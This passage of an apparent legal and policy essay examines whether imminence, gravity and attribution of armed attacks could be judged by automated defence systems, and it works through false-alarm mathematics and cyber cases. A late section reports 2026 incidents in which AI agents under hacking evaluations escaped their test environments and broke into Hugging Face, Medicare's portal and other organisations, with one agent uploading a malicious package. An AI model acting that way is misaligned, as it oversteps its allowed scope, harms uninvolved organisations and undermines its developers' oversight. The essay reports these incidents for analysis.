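The war also has serious defenders. In *Three independent justifications*, Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, argues among other things that if the United States and Iran were already at war, a new operation needs no new imminent threat. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie similarly argue that once attacks by Iran and its allies had triggered a right of self-defence, the right lasted until Iran lost the will or the capacity to continue attacking. Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, also treats the 2026 operation as the continuation of an existing conflict.

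Their argument depends on hostilities having continued, which Finucane denies. The American defence secretary had announced a ceasefire in June 2025. Even Schmitt, who thought Israel and Iran had long been at war, wanted a new justification in 2025 when the fighting changed character after a lull. If the right to use force never lapsed between old enemies, an automated response system could treat every later incident as part of the same war and never have to assess imminence.

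Dunlap also argues that the threat was imminent in the wider, modern sense. Thirteen years earlier, he had found too little evidence on the same question, but he thinks both the facts and the law have changed since. He stresses how much harm a nuclear weapon would do, and quotes Rubio's estimate that within a year to eighteen months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. He adds that Iran's air defences were weak after the 2025 war and might soon recover.

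Part of Dunlap's argument fits the last-window test, since if Iran were beyond reach, its victims could no longer defend themselves against it. But the test also requires the state to show that its adversary has committed itself to an attack, and here Dunlap relies largely on Iran's record and rhetoric. Iran's weak air defences are even poorer evidence of its intentions. They made it a good time to attack Iran, but they would have done so even if Iran had been planning nothing.

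D'Alessandra applied both the time-based test and the wider test and found no public evidence of an imminent Iranian attack under either. She quotes the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who had treated the nuclear threat as an important factor in assessing the 2025 operation. They thought the threat was less imminent in 2026 because the earlier bombing had set Iran's programme back.

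Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official at the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, would drop the imminence requirement. In *"Imminence" Is the Wrong Standard for Iran*, he asks when the attack on Pearl Harbor became imminent, and whether a threat is imminent while the enemy might still call off the attack. He would instead ask whether a threat poses an unacceptable risk that no means short of war can reduce enough. He considers this an "inherently political" judgement for the president, with some role for Congress but none for intelligence analysts.

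Feith's questions are hard to answer, but mostly for a test that judges imminence by time. Bethlehem and Schmitt widened imminence so that a state need not wait until the missiles are fuelled. Feith's main precedent also gives him little support. Kennedy did act against Soviet missiles in Cuba before anyone was about to fire them, but his lawyers avoided relying on self-defence and based the naval quarantine on the approval of the Organization of American States. A standard of unacceptable risk would let every government decide for itself when its fears justify a war. It would also be a strange standard to give a machine, since Feith does not trust even the intelligence services to apply it.

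### The inputs a system would need

The table shows the information a system would need, under each position, to decide whether it was too early to use force. Any use of force must also be necessary and proportionate.

| Position | Launch or damage detected | Time to impact | Intent | Capability | Past conduct | Later chances to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an attack occurs | Yes, damage | No | No | No | No | No |
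| Attack under way (Dinstein) | Yes, launch | Helpful | Only to show that the attacker is committed | No | No | No |
| Attack close in time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helpful | No |
| Several factors (Bethlehem) | No | Yes, as one factor | Yes, to judge probability | Yes, to judge harm | Yes | Yes |
| Last window (Schmitt, Tallinn experts) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Helpful | Yes |
| Preventive force | No | No | Suspicion is enough | Future capability is enough | Usually | Sometimes |
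| **Can a sensor supply it?** | Usually, though an order to attack may look like ordinary traffic | For a missile, yes; for code, only if it shows when it will run | No; this takes intelligence about people | Partly, by analysing the code or weapon | No; it comes from records that people select | No; it is a forecast of the defender's own options |

A system built on either of the two narrowest positions could rely mostly on instruments. Engineers can test a damage sensor and add a second one in case the first fails. They would still have to rule out accidents, since a transformer may catch fire without an attack.

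From the third position onwards, the judgment depends on what someone abroad has decided or might decide. An AI model's estimate of that can be no better than the intercepted messages it works from, however capable the model is, and an adversary who knows of the interception can plant false ones. Leaders also change their minds, so a correct report on Monday that a government intends to attack on Friday may be wrong by Wednesday.

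Past conduct causes a different problem, because a country's record hardly changes from one day to the next. A program that takes it into account will always be quicker to attack a country with a bad record than any other. The same odd message would lead to a counterattack if it seemed to come from an old enemy, but only to an inquiry if it seemed to come from a friendly neighbour. That may be a sensible way to allocate suspicion, but it means that anyone who wants to provoke a war could try to do so by impersonating the old enemy.

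Wider tests are therefore harder to automate, because they depend more on intentions and policy choices, and a system using them is easier to trigger by mistake. The mistakes are also harder to discover. Someone can check a report of a burning transformer by going to look at it, but if A's system strikes on the basis that B had decided to attack, and B then does not attack, A can always claim that the strike prevented it.

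These tests leave people more time to think. The state in the pipeline example has up to two weeks, and Rubio spoke of a year or more. Neither case needs a decision at machine speed, and a machine would judge intent badly, which is a reason to leave the judgement to people. Brandis argued that a state facing a split-second attack may act before that moment arrives, so if the warning comes days earlier, ministers can decide then too. The difficult case is one in which the last evidence of commitment and the last chance to act fall within the same second.

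Governments may not keep to that division of labour. Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026) observe in *Retaliatory sovereignty* that claims to self-defence increasingly rely on predictive risk assessments and algorithmic threat identification, and some would widen the concept of imminence further, arguing that AI predicts better than people do.

### The code in A's power grid

The hidden code in A's grid gives whoever controls it access to the network, but access is not itself an attack. Hayward (2017), in *Evaluating the "Imminence" of a Cyber Attack*, reports that most experts do not count spying or data theft as an armed attack, whereas making a generator overheat and catch fire would qualify. But the same access often allows both spying and attack, so a spy who can read a substation's settings may need only one more command to change them.

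The Tallinn experts dealt with this by asking what would trigger the code. They compared a logic bomb, code that runs by itself once certain conditions arise, to a mine laid in a shipping lane. Planting a logic bomb counts as an imminent armed attack if those conditions are likely to arise. Planting code that waits for an order may only give whoever planted it the ability to attack later. An attack with that code becomes imminent only once the attacker has decided to use it and the victim is about to lose the chance of an effective defence. The code in A's grid exchanges messages with a server in C, which suggests that it waits for orders, although it might also contain a timer.

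On the narrowest view, A may not use force until the first equipment fails. Since the damage may take less than a second, a counterattack by that point would be useful only against whatever was still to come.

On Dinstein's view, A may act once the order to wreck equipment has left the server. If the messages are encrypted, that order may look exactly like a routine check-in. Even if A's system recognised the order, disabling the server would be too late to stop it, though isolating the substation might keep it from arriving.

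If the attack need only be close in time, A should look for signs that an order is coming. For example, the server might send a destructive component to code that had only copied files. A good system could detect this change within milliseconds, and it is probably the best warning A can hope for. But B might intend to use the component that night or keep it in place for years in case of war.

Bethlehem's factors would let A also consider other evidence, such as B's attacks on other grids and the number of hospitals that depend on this one. If B's record were bad enough and enough hospitals were at risk, a routine check-in could be enough for A's system to reach its threshold, even with no sign that B had decided to attack.

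Finding the code weakens A's case under the last-window test in one respect, because A can now try to remove the code and its chances of defending itself may be improving. To meet the test, A would need good reason to believe that there were other copies it could not find or disable in time, and evidence that B had committed itself to using them. The system might be able to estimate the number of copies from the traffic, but evidence of B's commitment would have to come from intelligence.

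A supporter of preventive force would not require any of this. They would have let A attack on the day it discovered the code, because B is hostile and has a way into the grid. The same reasoning would let B attack A over any code that A's spies have left in B's grid.

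## Whether imminence can be turned into a forecast

Except on the narrowest reading of Article 51, a state acting in self-defence may have to judge an armed attack that has not happened yet. Ministers express such judgements in words like "likely" or "about to", but an automated system needs a number. The obvious one is the probability that an armed attack will follow, given the signals received so far. The system responds if that probability exceeds a threshold.

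The forecast also needs a time limit. Suppose a hostile neighbour has a 0.1% chance of attacking on any given day. The chance of at least one attack is about 31% over a year and 97% over ten years, although the neighbour's behaviour hasn't changed. Without a time limit, a program would rate an attack by almost any lasting enemy as nearly certain. Someone has to decide whether the forecast covers the next minute, week or year, and that decision settles much of the dispute over how close an attack must be.

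### The cost of each kind of error

Where to set the threshold depends on how bad two mistakes would be. A false positive leads the state to counterattack when nobody was going to attack it. A miss leaves it to suffer an attack that a counterattack would have stopped. Let p be the probability of an attack, W the harm done by a wrongful counterattack, and L the harm that a justified one would prevent. Counterattacking then does less harm on average than waiting if

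p × L > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + L).

If a wrongful counterattack and a missed attack are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Someone who sets it at 90% is treating a wrongful counterattack as nine times as bad, and someone who sets it at 1% is treating a missed attack as 99 times as bad. Engineers can't discover these ratios by testing.

Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, describe much the same calculation. A state would estimate the damage it might suffer by waiting, the damage it might cause by striking needlessly, and the damage its enemy would do in response. They doubt that leaders considering war weigh false positives against false negatives in as much detail as health policymakers routinely do. To set a threshold, a government would at least have to make the comparison.

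A government might choose the threshold badly, since most of the harm from a wrongful counterattack falls on foreigners, who have no vote. The law doesn't leave the choice to the government either. Choosing a threshold looks very much like exercising discretion, and the International Court of Justice's 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which Roscini quotes, called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'".

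Another defect of comparing harms is that the formula permits force even at a tiny probability if the feared harm is large enough, which is close to the reasoning behind preventive force. To stay within the law, a programmer would have to add a minimum probability that applies however large the feared harm, and the law does not specify one.

In practice, unelected people may set the figure. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, warns that international law is ceding authority to "silent decisions" made by defence contractors and military commands. Such decision-makers can tolerate a good deal of error. According to Roscini, Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants in Gaza, seems to have produced false positives in 10% of cases during testing, and the army deployed it with limited human supervision. Lavender selects targets in an ongoing war,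 so its error rate doesn't show how well software detects attacks, but it suggests how much error an army at war may accept.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a national defence system examines a million suspicious events a year, and one of them precedes an armed attack. The detector is very good. It catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless events, or one in 10,000. Since 999,999 of the events are harmless, it raises about 100 false alarms a year, against an average of 0.99 true ones. The chance that any given alarm is right is therefore

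0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

A system that counterattacked at every alarm would wrongly attack someone about twice a week, even though it classifies 99.99% of events correctly. The commander needs to know how likely an alarm is to signal a real attack. That depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of examined events that are real attacks.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of an attack from one in a million to about one in a hundred, which is ample reason to wake an analyst or disconnect a computer. By the formula above, the alarm would justify a counterattack only if a missed attack were about 100 times as bad as a wrongful counterattack.

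For alarms to be right 90% of the time, the detector could raise only about 0.11 false alarms a year, or one for every nine million harmless events. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, testers would need to observe about 27 million harmless events without a false alarm, which would take 27 years at a million a year. They could replay recorded traffic much faster, but the result would hold only if future traffic resembled the recordings.

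A second check is an easier way to improve the odds. If it examined every alarm and passed 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, about one false alarm and 0.94 true ones would get through each year, so a confirmed alarm would be right about 48% of the time. Adding a third check of the same quality would raise that to about 99% if its errors were independent of those of the first two, but the system would then miss about one real attack in nine.

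The important word there is "independently". Suppose a faulty software update makes equipment across the country send strange messages. Two programs that read the same messages may both mistake them for an attack, and so may a third. If only five of the 100 false alarms have causes that fool every check, adding checks achieves very little:

| System | Real attacks caught | False alarms a year | Alarms that are right |
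|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 99% | 100 | 1% |
| With a second, independent check | 94% | 1 | 48% |
| With a third, independent check | 89% | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two checks in all, with five shared false alarms | 94% | 6 | 14% |
| Three checks in all, with five shared false alarms | 89% | 5 | 15% |

Deeks and colleagues describe a related problem with chains of algorithms, in which a small bias in one program's output skews the input to each program after it.

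Checks that finish within milliseconds will mostly draw on the same network data. Evidence that could fail independently, such as a satellite picture or a telephone call to a power station, usually takes minutes or hours to obtain. A state will therefore seldom have confirmation that is both very fast and largely independent.

False alarms also affect the people supposed to supervise the system. Staff who get 100 false alarms for each true one will learn to dismiss alarms. If the system has not been wrong for years, they may stop checking it. Leys therefore treats false positives and trust as a single problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*.

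### The argument for acting years ahead

Some lawyers think better forecasting should change the law itself. In 2022 Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, argued that intelligent machines should be allowed to act in self-defence against threats that are not yet imminent. ("Embodied" means that the AI is built into a robot, though little in the argument depends on this.) Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

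1. **The law makes states wait too long.** By the time an attack has occurred or is plainly imminent, there may be little left to defend, and the response may amount to a reprisal, which the law generally forbids.
2. **Machines will see further ahead than people.** Grimal and Pollard start from an American general's account in 2021 of software that looks days ahead, and expect later systems to look much further.
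3. **Some chains of events pass a point of no return.** After that point an attack is inevitable unless someone intervenes, and a machine could recognise the point long before the attack.
4. **A machine that has calculated every move can tell when force is the last resort.** In their example, a machine in 2021 foresees a threat due in 2029. It applies the last-resort test to the circumstances it has forecast for 2029, instead of to those of 2021.
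5. **Acting early will sometimes do less harm.** The machine would have to count the harm to civilians and consider whether anyone could repair the damage afterwards, which goes beyond what the law now requires.

Grimal and Pollard accept that most lawyers consider such action unlawful today. Much of their article concerns propaganda. For instance, a machine that had identified a foreign leader as a future aggressor might turn the population against that leader, which they consider preferable to bombing the country after it attacks. They also ask whether the machine should be able to authorise direct force if nothing else would work, but leave the question open.

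If the second and third premises were true, the conclusion would be hard to reject. A state that knew an attack would come in 2029, and that only force could prevent it, would gain little by waiting.

Roscini replies that Grimal and Pollard mistake probability for certainty. International politics, unlike chess, is not limited to two players and a fixed set of legal moves. Grimal and Pollard partly concede this when they write that a machine may be unable to predict "the" future but might one day predict all possible futures. A complete list of possible futures would include some in which the attack never comes, so it could not show that the attack was inevitable.

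Certainty can't be the legal standard, though, because people don't have it either. Anyone who accepts a right to act before an attack accepts that states will act on forecasts. A forecast for 2029 is hard to rely on because so many things have to go as predicted. If an attack requires ten separate developments, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten occur is about 35%. Some of those developments will also depend on what the forecasting state does in the meantime.

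Grimal and Pollard mention a Soviet satellite system that wrongly reported an American missile launch, but they argue that the unreliability of past or present technology should not limit a discussion of future machines. That is reasonable up to a point, and AI has improved enormously since they wrote. However, better technology does not make armed attacks more common, so a future detector would still have to distinguish a few real attacks from a very large number of harmless events.

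More warning also leaves more time for peaceful means. Roscini quotes the legal scholar Chris O'Meara, who argues that the longer the gap between the expected attack and the response, the greater the pressure on the threatened state to resolve the matter peacefully. A warning in 2021 of an attack in 2029 allows eight years for negotiation, sanctions and better defences. The second premise therefore weakens the fourth, because a machine that can calculate every outcome should be very good at finding one that avoids war.

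Both sides would have such a machine. If B's machine predicted that A was going to strike early, B would also face an attack that was inevitable unless B acted. By Grimal and Pollard's reasoning, both states could then claim a right to strike, each because of the other's forecast. They consider rival machines, but mainly the risk that the machines would bluff or disable each other.

### Too few attacks to learn from

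Machine learning finds patterns in past examples, but Deeks and colleagues point out that the world has recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945. Those attacks also happened in such different circumstances that comparing them may be useless. A government may threaten force to get a reaction, without planning to use it. Iraq massed troops near Kuwait before invading in 1990, and moved troops towards the border again later in the decade without invading.

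Deeks and colleagues think the shortage of data may not be a problem for cyber operations. Networks do record millions of break-ins, enough to train a program to detect them. But hardly any of those break-ins led to an armed attack, so the program would have almost no examples from which to learn which intrusions will end with, say, a wrecked power station. The 99% detection rate in the example above would have to come largely from simulated attacks.

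The same article mentions software that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, and suggests that a defence system could similarly run through millions of possible attacks and responses. This works in Go because the rules define every legal move and determine who has won. Real crises have no such rules, so a program trained on simulated ones learns how the people who built the simulation expect an enemy to behave.

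Those expectations will differ between countries. Deeks and colleagues expect a state that hesitates to use force to choose different historical examples from a state that is readier to fight. Two well-built systems could then produce different forecasts from the same signals, much as the two governments would have disagreed about whether an attack was coming.

Scarce data on past attacks is less of an obstacle for current AI models, which are also trained on histories, speeches and military doctrine and can reason about an unfamiliar crisis much as a human analyst would. But their probabilities are still very hard to check. Testing whether attacks follow nine times out of ten when a model gives a 90% chance would require many such forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasts about elections or ceasefires could supply some evidence, but a model that predicts elections well may still predict armed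 attacks badly.

### What "90% likely" leaves out

Even a sound probability would not be enough by itself. Deeks and colleagues argue that a machine that reports only a 90% likelihood of attack is not transparent and invites automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even against one's own judgement. The temptation to defer would be especially strong here, because an official who wrongly overrules the machine may leave the country open to attack.

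They want the system to disclose its evidence, such as satellite images of troop movements, signs that the other state is stockpiling weapons, and that state's behaviour in similar situations. Leaders could then add what they know from other sources and notice what the system missed. Roscini agrees that a 90% figure alone would arguably be insufficient and that the system must at least give its grounds.

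Officials given a figure such as "90%" need to know what it measures. It might mean that the detector catches 90% of real attacks, or that an attack is 90% likely now that the alarm has sounded. In the false-alarm example above, those two figures were 99% and 1%. Officials also need to know what period the forecast covers and how common the system assumes attacks to be.

At machine speed, an explanation of the forecast would come too late to guide the response, but the government would still need one afterwards. Other states are unlikely to accept what Deeks and colleagues describe as "We went to war because the computer told us to." An AI model can now produce a fluent explanation on request, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the forecast.

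*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) considers two principles from the ethics of war that also involve probabilities: a war should have a reasonable prospect of success, and leaders should consider how likely force is to escalate. As the title suggests, Renic fears that relying on AI would crowd out judgement. Leaders can avoid this by treating the AI's probability estimate as one piece of evidence among several. An automated counterattack gives them no time to weigh the estimate against other evidence, because the response starts as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold.

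### A forecast for A's power grid

A's system starts from foreign code already inside the grid's controls, not from a million miscellaneous events. Suppose the server in C sends that code a new component, and that such deliveries are as informative as the detector above, occurring before 99% of real attacks but on only one in 10,000 harmless days. The delivery then multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900.

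The result depends on how likely an attack was before the signal. If code like this is used in an attack on one day in 1,000, the signal raises the probability of an attack to about 91%. At one day in 10,000, the probability is about 50%, and at one day in 100,000, about 9%. Nobody has records of enough cases to say which figure is right. Analysts could easily disagree by a factor of ten and so draw opposite conclusions from the same signal.

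The uncertainty matters less for mild responses. If damage to the grid would be 20 times as bad as a needless local power cut, the threshold for isolating the substation is about 5%, and all three estimates exceed it. For disabling the server in C, A's ministers might insist on 90%, which only the highest estimate reaches. In weighing the benefit of disabling it, they should count only the damage that isolating the substation would not prevent. Damaging B's control network calls for even more evidence, because even the highest estimate, 91%, is only the probability that an attack is coming, and B may not be behind it.

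## Recognising an armed attack and identifying who launched it

Even a near-certain attack on A's grid gives A no right to use force unless the attack is grave enough to count as an armed attack. Before striking B, A must also know that the attack is B's.

### Scale and effects

The usual test of whether force is grave enough to be an armed attack comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States argued that it was supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, to defend El Salvador and other neighbours, which it said Nicaragua was attacking by arming rebels there. The Court rejected this defence and held that supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack. It distinguished the gravest forms of force, which are armed attacks, from lesser forms, which are unlawful but give no right of self-defence. Sending an armed band across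 a border is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" match those of an attack by regular troops and exceed those of "a mere frontier incident".

The Court gave no figures, and later rulings have not made the threshold much clearer. In 2003 the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. Two years later, a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia held that border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when soldiers died.

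The United States does not accept the gravity threshold. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. Supporters of this view worry that an enemy could otherwise keep up a series of attacks, each too small to justify a forcible reply. Critics answer that the threshold exists to stop border clashes from becoming wars. Under the American reading, a program would not have to grade attacks by gravity, but it would still have to distinguish force from other hostile acts, and it would have grounds to counterattack much more often.

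Governments also apply these ideas to computer networks. Schmitt and Pakkam found that every state that has addressed the matter judges whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its consequences. States widely agree that substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects is enough. They agree less about operations that cause no physical damage. France would treat considerable economic damage as a possible armed attack, so wiping a large bank's records might qualify.

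Physical damage does not always settle the matter either. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 and reportedly built by the United States and Israel, altered the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant (Haataja, 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*). It probably wrecked about a thousand of them. The lawyers who wrote the first Tallinn Manual disagreed about whether this was an armed attack, even though they had plenty of time to consider the case.

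### The same intrusion for different purposes

A court can apply an effects test after the effects have occurred, but a defender's system has to apply it while the intruder is still moving between machines. At that stage, intruders with different aims look much the same, because spies, thieves and saboteurs all steal passwords, map the network and try to gain administrator privileges.

Hackers spent months in 2015 inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies, collecting passwords and studying the control systems. On 23 December they opened circuit breakers by remote control and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. For most of those months, an automated system could have classified the intrusion as espionage on good evidence. It is doubtful that even the blackout was an armed attack, because engineers restored the power so quickly.

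NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, looked like ordinary extortion because it encrypted computers and demanded a ransom. Within days, researchers found that paying could not have recovered the files, because its creators had designed it to destroy data.

Australia's official position partly addresses this difficulty by counting the "reasonably expected" direct and indirect consequences of an operation, so a state need not wait for them to happen. But when an intruder has gained an administrator's powers and not yet used them, the consequences a state should expect still depend on the intruder's intentions.

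France would also let a state count several small cyberattacks as one armed attack if their combined effects are serious enough and they come from one attacker or several acting together. A program that combined incidents this way would have to identify who was behind each one before it could determine whether there had been an armed attack.

### Which machine, which people, which state

Attribution covers three easily confused questions: which machine sent the hostile commands, which person or group controlled it, and which state, if any, is legally responsible for those people.

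Software can often identify the machine an attack came from within a second, but identifying the people behind it takes longer. Investigators compare the code, the language of any comments in it, the hours the intruders work and the servers they have used before. AI has made these comparisons much faster, but attackers can fake most of these traces. Identifying the responsible state requires evidence linking the attackers to a government, which is more likely to be a payroll or an intercepted order than anything in the victim's network.

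The International Law Commission set out the main legal standards in 2001. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its army and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It can become responsible for other private conduct by adopting it afterwards, as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

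"Control" is the most difficult criterion. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' abuses, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them and helped choose their targets. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the particular operations. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. Under the ICJ's standard, a government could pay a group of hackers, supply their tools and suggest targets without being responsible for a given attack.

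No treaty specifies how certain a state must be before it uses force in self-defence. When states sue each other, the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States blamed Iran for the mine that hit an American frigate in 1988. Its evidence included other mines found nearby, whose serial numbers matched Iranian stock. Fifteen years after the explosion, the Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

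Governments tend to set themselves a lower standard of proof. Brian Egan, Koh's successor, said in 2016 that a state must draw reasonable conclusions from the information it has, but need not be certain or publish its evidence before acting. Advisers to the Dutch government had been stricter in 2011, requiring adequate proof of an attack's source and convincing proof of who was responsible. Russia and China, which other states often accuse, insist that accusers produce their evidence.

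Egan's standard is more realistic for decisions that cannot wait for a court. It is still hard for an automated system to meet, because what is reasonable depends partly on how easily the state could have learned more. A government whose system struck after a millisecond would have to explain why it could not have waited an hour to gather more information.

### Iraq in 1998, North Korea in 2018

In early February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified American military networks while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq in a dispute over weapons inspections. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. After about three weeks, the investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California, whose homes the FBI searched on 25 February. Israeli police arrested their 18-year-old mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum,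 in March.

The political context made this mistake more likely. The network data alone would have given an analyst little reason to suspect Iraq, but the crisis and the troops on their way to the Gulf suggested a motive and made the timing look suspicious. Giving an automated system more background information may therefore not improve its answer.

In 2018, attackers deliberately misled investigators about who they were. During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February, a program later named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the organisers' Wi-Fi, website and other systems. Part of the program carried a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which matched the work of North Korean hackers. Some researchers saw resemblances to Chinese code.

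By late February, American intelligence officials were telling reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had tried to make North Korea look guilty. In March, the security company Kaspersky showed publicly that the record pointing to North Korea was forged, because it listed a compiler older than some of the program's features. The United States charged six Russian officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

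An immediate counterattack on North Korea would have come while Kim Jong Un's sister was in the stadium as South Korea's guest. A current AI model might well detect the forgery that pointed to North Korea in minutes, but forgers can use the same models to check their work before they release it.

### AI agents that nobody sent

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems without their developers intending it, whereas the teenagers and the Russian officers had meant to break in.

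On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's production systems, which host AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had used its own AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days, but it still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. According to DW, a Hugging Face founder later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

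That suspicion was correct. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment without direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and searched for the test answers, treating Hugging Face as a possible source. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to realise that its own models were responsible. Its later technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Making the link required records from both companies.

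The news prompted Anthropic, a rival laboratory, to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. Anthropic could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

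In one case, the Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The model used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems, although it had not known the company existed when it uploaded the package. To the company, this would have looked like a targeted attack through its software suppliers, a technique often associated with state intelligence services.

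The intrusion most relevant to governments happened in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

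Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. More such cases may remain undiscovered. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two further incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

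### If the intruder had come from a rival state

Suppose the Medicare intruder had operated from the territory of a state hostile to Australia, and an automated defence had been monitoring its activity. The defence would have detected a foreign program trying to get into one government health agency before dawn, failing, and moving on to another. It would also have detected the program making a server run outside commands, reading internal files, then writing a small test file and reading it back. A saboteur might begin the same way, to check that destructive code could be installed later.

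The system could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that a foreign government was preparing something, and probably no recorded event would have corrected it. The best evidence of the agent's aim was in OpenAI's logs. Anthropic likewise learned what its models had believed from transcripts that no victim could see. If the developer were in a hostile country, that country's government might not hand over such records, and the defender might not believe them if it did.

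Sophistication has also become a weaker sign of state involvement. Analysts used to treat the use of previously unknown flaws and patient, multi-stage operations as signs of a state, because few others had the resources for them. OpenAI's models did both during a test. A system trained on older cases would now attribute attacks to governments too often, unless its owners corrected for this.

None of these intrusions came close to being an armed attack, so a well-designed system would have isolated the affected machines and done nothing more. The next intrusion might do more damage. In early July, OpenAI's agents used an internal software service so heavily that it stopped working, and the controls of a power grid might fail under a similar load.

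Lawyers disagree about whether unintended damage on that scale could be an armed attack. An effects test alone suggests it could, but in *Oil Platforms* the ICJ asked whether certain mines and missiles had been aimed specifically at the United States, which suggests intention matters. Responsibility would depend on who ran the agent. If a private company did, its government would be responsible only if it had instructed, directed or controlled the company's conduct. If an army laboratory ran the same test with the same model, the state would probably be responsible even though nobody had ordered the intrusion. Haataja reaches a compatible view by treating autonomous software as a tool of the people who use it.

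*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) calls for investigators to establish whether someone ordered an agent's harmful behaviour, or whether it arose from unexpected autonomous action, a malfunction or a hijacking. This is sensible, but in 2026 the companies took days or months to find out what their own agents had done.

### The server in State C

Suppose A's system is 99% sure that it has found the right machine in C, and A's analysts are 85% sure which group controls it and 80% sure that B directs the group. Multiplying these gives about a 67% chance that B is responsible. If the chance that an attack is coming is 91%, the highest of the earlier estimates, the chance that B is about to attack A falls to about 61%. Both results assume that the doubts are independent. The justification for damaging B's control network depends on every step, and a mistake would make A the attacker.

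To stop the messages, A needs only to find the right machine, but that machine may belong to a bystander. The agents that entered Hugging Face sent some of their traffic through an application that another company's customer had left open without a password. They also passed commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, which the compromised machines checked every five seconds. An automatic counterattack on the source of the commands could have disabled the bystander's application or part of Hugging Face's own site.

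C has done nothing wrong, and the Charter's ban on force protects it as much as it protects B. A's right of self-defence against B does not obviously extend to using force against C. The International Law Commission confirmed that self-defence excuses an otherwise unlawful act, but expressly left open what this means for third states.

Some governments, including those of the United States and Australia, say that a state may use force on the territory an attack is coming from if the state there is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. They developed the argument mainly for terrorist groups, and other governments, such as those of Mexico and Brazil, have challenged it. Supporters generally expect the threatened state to ask for help first when time allows. C might well have switched the server off if A had asked.

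No government can answer a telephone call and act on it in half a second. If that were enough to make C "unable" to help, every country would count as "unable" whenever an attack was quick enough, and the condition would protect nobody.

A might instead accuse C of letting B use its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not *knowingly* allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, and that control of the territory does not by itself prove knowledge. States disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks. C seems to know nothing about the server, and even if it did know, failing to stop someone else's attack would not be an armed attack by C.

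The effects test also applies to A's response, so switching off the server for an hour without harming anyone would probably not be a use of force against C. But if a hospital in C relies on the server, disabling it could injure patients. Even a harmless shutdown might violate C's sovereignty. France takes a broad view of such violations, while Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and Haataja finds the thresholds uncertain. A might also have grounds for acting that do not depend on attribution.

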